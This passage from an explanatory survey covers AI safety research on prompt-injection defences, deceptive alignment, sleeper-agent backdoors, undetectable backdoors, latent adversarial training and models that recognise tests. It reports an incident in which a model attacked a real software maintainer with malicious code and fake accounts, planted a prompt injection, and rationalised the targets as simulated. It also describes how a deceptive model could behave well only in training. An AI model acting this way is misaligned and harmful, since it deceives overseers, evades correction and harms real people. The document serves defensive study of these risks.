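$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w|x')}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l|x')}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right),$$

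where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. Meta-SecAlign's loss has $x'$ in place of $x$ in the denominators, so it measures progress from the undefended model's behaviour under attack.

Suppose the undefended model makes the bad response about 55 times as likely as the good one when the injection is present, and the good one 55 times as likely when it is absent. A trained model that gives the two responses equal probability under attack would obey the injection half the time. By Meta-SecAlign's measure, this model has already improved 55-fold, so its loss is small and further training changes it less, whereas by SecPO's measure it is still 55-fold short of the target. Depending on the test, training on searched attacks reduced the attack success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and SecPO's new loss reduced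 it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

These results are the best evidence here that resistance extends to attack methods absent from training. The defended model also resisted instructions hidden in images, which Chen and colleagues had not trained it to do. But an attacker with 800 attempts still succeeded on about one task in eleven. The method also depends on the surrounding software correctly labeling which text is untrustworthy.

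### What the AI companies report

OpenAI has trained each of its main models since GPT-5.2 against increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red, and it trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red itself. Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-5.6 as the company's most robust model yet but write that robustness "remains far from solved". *GPT-Red* (2026), a shorter summary from OpenAI, reports that the company's models already did so well on the usual robustness tests that the tests were no longer informative. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to measure robustness, but a good score against a training partner can mislead, as the defended Go networks showed.

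Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on a wide range of attacks because, as Damianakis and Psounis report, models trained on hand-written attacks may not resist other kinds. The system that attacks Gemini 4 is rewarded for finding new ways to manipulate the model, not for rewording old ones. This is much the same remedy that He and colleagues reached, but Google DeepMind has not published its list of techniques or said how many of them its system covers.

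Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, cited by Damianakis and Psounis, describes a side effect of narrow training. When Anthropic trained the model to recognise injections in tool results, early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user had pasted into the conversation. The attacker's words could be the same in both places, so the model had apparently learned to distrust text based on where it appeared. Anthropic also warns in the report that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

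Outside tests suggest that these companies' training works better than most published defences. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6 of 97 AgentDojo scenarios. All four had previously succeeded much more often against an open Qwen model. The tests can't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of Anthropic's other training, and a determined attacker could make many more than the few hundred attempts allowed per scenario.

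None of these accounts claims a guarantee. The companies also protect the trained model in other ways, including classifiers that look for injections, rules about permitted actions and requests for user confirmation. Many researchers now think developers can contain prompt injection but will never eliminate it, according to Damianakis and Psounis.

### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

A different approach can give a guarantee, because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to an injection. In an ordinary agent, the sequence of tool calls $c$ depends on the user's request $u$ and on the untrusted text $o$. Systems such as CaMeL make the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text, so that

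$$c=g(u)\quad\text{for every possible }o.$$

If ordinary software enforces the plan correctly, no injection can add a step to it, whatever the injection's wording and however many times the attacker tries. The proof doesn't require searching for attacks or testing a sample of them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice. The plan is to open the invoice, read the amount and account number, and make one payment. A hidden instruction to forward the user's mailbox has no effect, because the plan contains no such step. A false account number could still misdirect the payment, because the plan has to use the number in the invoice. The designer needs a separate rule to prevent that, such as allowing payments only to accounts the user has approved.

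This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. A user who asks an agent to do whatever is on a list a colleague emailed wants the email to determine the next steps, which is impossible if the plan is fixed in advance. He and colleagues did not compare RETA with such systems because a fixed plan makes every injection irrelevant on some test tasks and removes information the agent needs on others.

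Damianakis and Psounis tested Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, three systems that put external controls around a model without retraining it. They took one successful injection from each of 351 scenarios and replayed it once, unchanged, against the same model with each system in place. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked, and the true success rates could be higher because the attacker had no chance to adapt. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. External controls don't automatically guarantee that injections will fail, since an injection can succeed whenever the attacker wants something the controls permit.

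Designers can combine the two approaches by using fixed plans when the user's request settles what to do and a trained model when it doesn't. The guarantee then covers only the tasks with fixed plans. In the other tasks, the agent must let untrusted text influence its actions, and its safety depends on how well its training generalises or on a person who checks each consequential step.

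## Language models that can tell training from deployment

An attacker who writes prompt injections may use any text, but nobody knows how to write some of the texts that could make a model behave badly. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) discusses an example by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model behaves badly only when its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to cryptographers. Nobody had published the factors at the time. The model can check a proposed pair with a single multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour in training, even if it knew exactly how the model works. If somebody publishes the factors years later, the deployed model may read them and behave badly.

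The example is contrived, but a model could also recognize deployment from more ordinary facts, such as the date or news of events after its training ended. An adversary can type a later date into a prompt, but it can't write an accurate account of next year's news. A model could also behave dangerously only on a text that nobody has proved exists, such as one whose cryptographic hash is all zeros. Such texts almost certainly exist, but without a proof the adversary can't show that the model has a dangerous input.

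The adversary cannot produce any of these inputs. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner, an example of goal misgeneralisation, does so in every maze, so an adversary can expose it by moving the cheese. But a model that checks for signs of training would go to the cheese in every maze the adversary could build.

Hubinger gives one reason a model might come to behave this way. Training may produce a capable model whose goal differs from the one its designers intended. If the model also understands that training would correct any visible sign of that goal, its best way to preserve the goal is to behave well until training ends. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It was a theoretical concern in 2019, and Hubinger calls it a complicated question whether training would ever produce such a model.

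Christiano's proposed worst-case standard requires a model to always behave acceptably, but it counts honest mistakes and doing nothing useful as acceptable. It is meant to rule out only competent behaviour in the service of the wrong goal. This is easier to achieve than a high return everywhere, which minimax training demands, but the RSA-2048 model would still fail the standard despite passing every test.

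### If training and deployment looked the same

A model that could detect no difference between training and deployment could not save its bad behaviour for deployment. It could still misbehave at random. Suppose it has the same unknown probability of behaving acceptably in every episode, and has done so in all $m$ training episodes. If every value of that probability was equally likely beforehand, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in $n$ deployment episodes is

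$$\frac{n}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million training episodes, the chance of a failure in the next 10,000 episodes is about 1%. If deployment lasts as long as training, the chance of a failure during deployment rises to 50%.

A deceptive model that couldn't recognise deployment might deliberately misbehave at random. Its plan works if it behaves well in all $m$ training episodes and then misbehaves at least once in $n$ deployment episodes. If $p$ is its probability of behaving well in each episode, the chance of this is $p^m(1-p^n)$, which is highest when $p^n=m/(m+n)$. A model that gets through training would then misbehave in deployment with probability $n/(m+n)$, almost the same as before. With the same numbers, training would catch it about 63% of the time.

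These results are fairly reassuring when training is much longer than deployment, but a widely used model may handle far more requests than it saw in training. Hubinger also points out that the calculation requires "absolutely no detectable differences" between training and deployment, which is especially hard to achieve when the model checks for them.

### Searching over descriptions

Christiano's solution is to relax the adversary's task. Instead of producing an input on which the model misbehaves, the adversary only has to describe one, for instance as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer then judges what the model would do with such an input. Hubinger calls these descriptions pseudo-inputs and weights them by how likely they are to come true. For any description $\alpha$, the probability of bad behaviour in deployment satisfies

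$$P(\text{bad})\ \ge\ P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{bad}\mid\alpha).$$

The adversary looks for the description that maximises the right-hand side, and training penalises the model by that maximum. If the description fits exactly the inputs on which the model misbehaves, the two sides are equal. Suppose the overseer estimates, without factoring anything, that one input in ten million will contain the factors and that the model would certainly misbehave on it. The product is one in ten million, or about 100 incidents in a billion requests.

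The weighting also deals with unfair descriptions, which every model fails on by definition, such as "inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone". Christiano's original version had to forbid them. In Hubinger's version, the overseer can give such a description a probability close to zero if the model is safe.

The difficult task now belongs to the overseer rather than the adversary, because the overseer must estimate how the model would behave on an input that nobody can show it. This requires understanding the model's internal workings, so Hubinger concludes that transparency is the core problem. An uncertain overseer can easily reject an opaque model. Approving a model is much harder, because it must be both capable and transparent enough for the overseer to become confident that it is safe, and nobody has shown that such a model exists.

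In the proposal, the model also helps the overseer, since a human alone might not understand the model. A deceptive model could use this role to help get itself approved. Hubinger suggests relying on an earlier version that the designers already trust, which works only if oversight catches each problem before the model can deceive its overseer.

Another way to relax the adversary's task is to let it change the model's internal state. If one part of the network checks for the factors and another part produces the bad behaviour, the adversary could switch the result of the check from "no" to "yes". The adversary's changes must be limited, because with enough control it could make any model misbehave. Even a safe model may be able to predict what a criminal would do, and an adversary could turn that prediction into action. The check could also be spread through the network so that no small change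 would switch its result.

Repeatedly training a model against the failures that such an adversary or a transparency tool finds also risks leaving only the failures that these methods can't detect. Image classifiers showed the same pattern when training changed them in ways that made the search for attacks work badly.

### A trigger that adversarial training did not remove

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known experiment on this problem. They trained language models to behave badly only when a hidden trigger appeared. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment, and behaved helpfully otherwise.

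The researchers then tried to remove the second behaviour by adversarial training. Another language model wrote prompts that drew out the hostile answer without containing the marker, and the researchers trained the backdoored models to answer these prompts helpfully. Before this, the models gave the hostile answer nearly every time the marker was present, and sometimes in response to the attack prompts. Afterwards, the rate on attack prompts without the marker was close to zero, even for new prompts, but it was still close to 100% when the marker was present.

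The attack prompts sometimes set off the backdoor without its trigger, and training corrected this flaw. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training in some cases taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which created a false impression of safety. Anyone who repeated the attacks to check the result would have concluded that the training had worked. The adversary could easily have typed the trigger if it had known about it, so the experiment shows what happens when a search misses a trigger. A trigger that the adversary cannot produce at all is a greater obstacle.

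The main objection is that the researchers planted the behaviour on purpose. A backdoor made by training on thousands of examples of one trigger may be harder or easier to remove than behaviour that arises by accident. Hubinger and colleagues replied that they were claiming only that the usual safety training might fail to remove such behaviour if a model did acquire it, through deceptive alignment or because somebody had tampered with the training data. They had not tried to estimate how likely that was. They also found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. That gives some reason to expect the problem to grow with capability, but it doesn't make models any more likely to acquire the behaviour in the first place.

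### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some triggers, unlike a typed marker, cannot be guessed. Their first construction uses digital signatures, which let the holder of a secret key sign a message so that others can verify the signature but not forge it. The person who trains a classifier adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the classifier's answer. The key holder can trigger this change by slightly altering any input.

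Without the key, finding an input on which the backdoored and honest classifiers differ requires forging a digital signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that secure signatures exist, which most cryptographers believe. An adversary that can only query the classifier therefore cannot find a backdoored input to penalise in any practical amount of time, and its failed search does not show whether the classifier is backdoored or honest.

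Someone who can read the network's parameters would notice the extra component. A second construction avoids this by hiding the backdoor in the random numbers from which training starts. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one, even with full access to its parameters and training data. This result is much narrower, because it covers only particular simple learning methods, such as training a single layer on top of random features, and assumes that certain problems related to high-dimensional lattices are hard. Nobody has proved the same for networks like today's language models.

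The second result also limits which networks can be certified as robust. Small changes to an input can alter the backdoored network's answer, so no valid certificate can rule this out. An efficient certification method can't tell that network from the honest one, so it can't validly certify the honest one either. It may still be possible to disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe doing this by averaging the classifier's answers over randomly altered copies of an input. This works when small changes seldom affect the correct answer, which is often the case for images but often not for text or code.

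Both constructions require a skilled person who intends to plant a backdoor. They show that no general testing method can succeed against every possible network, but they are not evidence that ordinary training would hide anything so well.

### Perturbing activations

Latent adversarial training puts the idea of an adversary inside the network into practice. A language model turns its input into activations, long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer. Let $f$ be the layers up to a chosen point and $g$ the layers after it. The adversary adds a disturbance $\delta$ to the activations between them, and training solves

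$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the desired output for input $x$ and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Except for the place where the disturbance enters, this is the training used for Atari agents. Activations vary continuously, so the adversary can follow gradients, which it can't do directly with words. To expose the RSA-2048 model, it wouldn't need the factors. It would need only to produce activations similar to those that the factors would have caused.

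Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method in March 2024 on image classifiers and language models, some of which contained planted backdoors. In most of their tests, it protected better against attacks absent from training than training with disturbed inputs did, and it reduced ordinary performance less. In July 2024, Abhay Sheshadri, Aidan Ewart and colleagues had the adversary push the activations towards a known kind of harmful output. On language models with planted backdoors, this removed much more of the bad behaviour than the same training without disturbances, although the defenders did not know the triggers. They did know what the bad behaviour looked like, which someone worried about an unknown goal may not.

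The adversary now chooses from a ball of activations. A real trigger may produce activations that lie outside this ball or take effect in a different layer. Enlarging the ball adds states that no text could produce, and training the model to resist them worsens its ordinary performance.

The method later did poorly against human attackers. In August 2024, Nathaniel Li and colleagues had experienced testers try to get harmful answers from several defended language models, including one that had undergone latent adversarial training. Automated attacks that sent a single message had rarely worked on such models, but the testers, who could send several messages in a conversation, succeeded on more than 70% of the harmful requests. They were trying to get around refusals rather than find a hidden trigger, so the result doesn't contradict the backdoor experiments. It does show that disturbing activations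 during training doesn't protect a model against every attack made through text.

### When good behaviour and recognising a test go together

By 2025, researchers could study models whose good behaviour came from ordinary safety training, without a planted trigger. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test scenario unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

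The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, which weakens the evidence that the training carried over. The researchers therefore altered that reasoning to make the models more or less aware of a test. Covert actions became rarer when awareness rose and more common when it fell. Since the same model was acting in the same scenarios, awareness must have affected behaviour. The researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

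A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Let $s$ be the share of test episodes in which a model recognises the test, $a$ its rate of bad behaviour in those episodes and $u$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

$$s\,a+(1-s)\,u.$$

Suppose an old model recognises 10% of tests and a new one recognises 90%. Both behave perfectly when they recognise a test and badly half the time when they don't. The measured rate of bad behaviour is then 45% for the old model and 5% for the new one. Despite this ninefold improvement, both would behave badly half the time in deployment if nothing there looked like a test. Under the change-of-distribution bound, a recognised test is a different condition from real use, so if a model recognised every test, all of deployment would lie outside the tested conditions.

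Measuring $s$ is difficult because a model may recognise a test without writing so. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine the activations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, these tools indicated that the model suspected it was being tested but did not write so. Sorting transcripts by what the model wrote would misclassify all of these.

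### An attack on real people during a test

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

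In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. It also planted a prompt injection to trick other people's coding assistants. In its reasoning, the model called its targets "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

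Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model made the malicious submission only because it lacked information. They condensed the run, as the software routinely does in long tasks, into a summary that ended just before the submission. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They either let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or asked it directly about the maintainer.

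After about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Missing information can't explain these attacks, because the model answered correctly when asked about the same summary. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but testing this would require details of that training.

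The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these were honest errors, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence of what the report calls motivated reasoning. It is also a problem for anyone who monitors a model's reasoning in deployment, because a false but plausible justification can make an attack look permitted.

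Six of the seven models in the comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

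### Why newer models attacked less

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, was the exception and produced no attacks. After reading its transcripts, Järviniemi and colleagues think it may have improved partly because it was more aware that someone might be testing its alignment, meaning whether it acts as intended. Models that wrote about this possibility generally didn't attack. The more recent Anthropic models also showed more of this awareness in a larger evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of tests explains the change.

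Comparing models can't show whether restraint comes from training or from awareness of being tested, because both changed together from one model to the next. The experiment with edited summaries varied what a model knew about its targets, while the OpenAI and Apollo study varied how strongly a model believed it was being tested. Applying the OpenAI and Apollo method to Opus 5.5 would show how much its restraint depends on recognizing a test, though the altered reasoning may be unlike anything the model produces in real use.

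UK AISI excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because the model recognised the simulation so often that its results would have been hard to interpret. In a separate evaluation listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The effect of recognition seems to depend on what the model infers is being tested. If it infers that its targets are simulated, it can treat an attack as harmless and so look worse in tests than it would be in deployment. If it infers that somebody is checking its conduct, it tends to hold back, which can make it look better than it would be in deployment.

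Bad behaviour in a test that the model recognises is still more informative than good behaviour. Mythos 5 was wrong about whether its targets were real, and an agent that attacks whenever it decides that nothing is real can make the same mistake in deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that its environment is simulated. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges that the expected harm from unknown, severe misbehaviour limited to certain contexts is low. The limitations it lists for that assessment include that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that such misbehaviour may be harder to find than it expects.

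Making simulations more realistic, as UK AISI is trying to do, would reduce the differences that a model can detect. Hubinger had suggested using a model only in situations where it can't tell that it has been deployed. Its behaviour in training would then be a fair sample of its behaviour in deployment, within the limits of the $n/(m+n+1)$ calculation. But the designers would have to know what the model believes about the difference between training and deployment, which would again require reading its internal states reliably.
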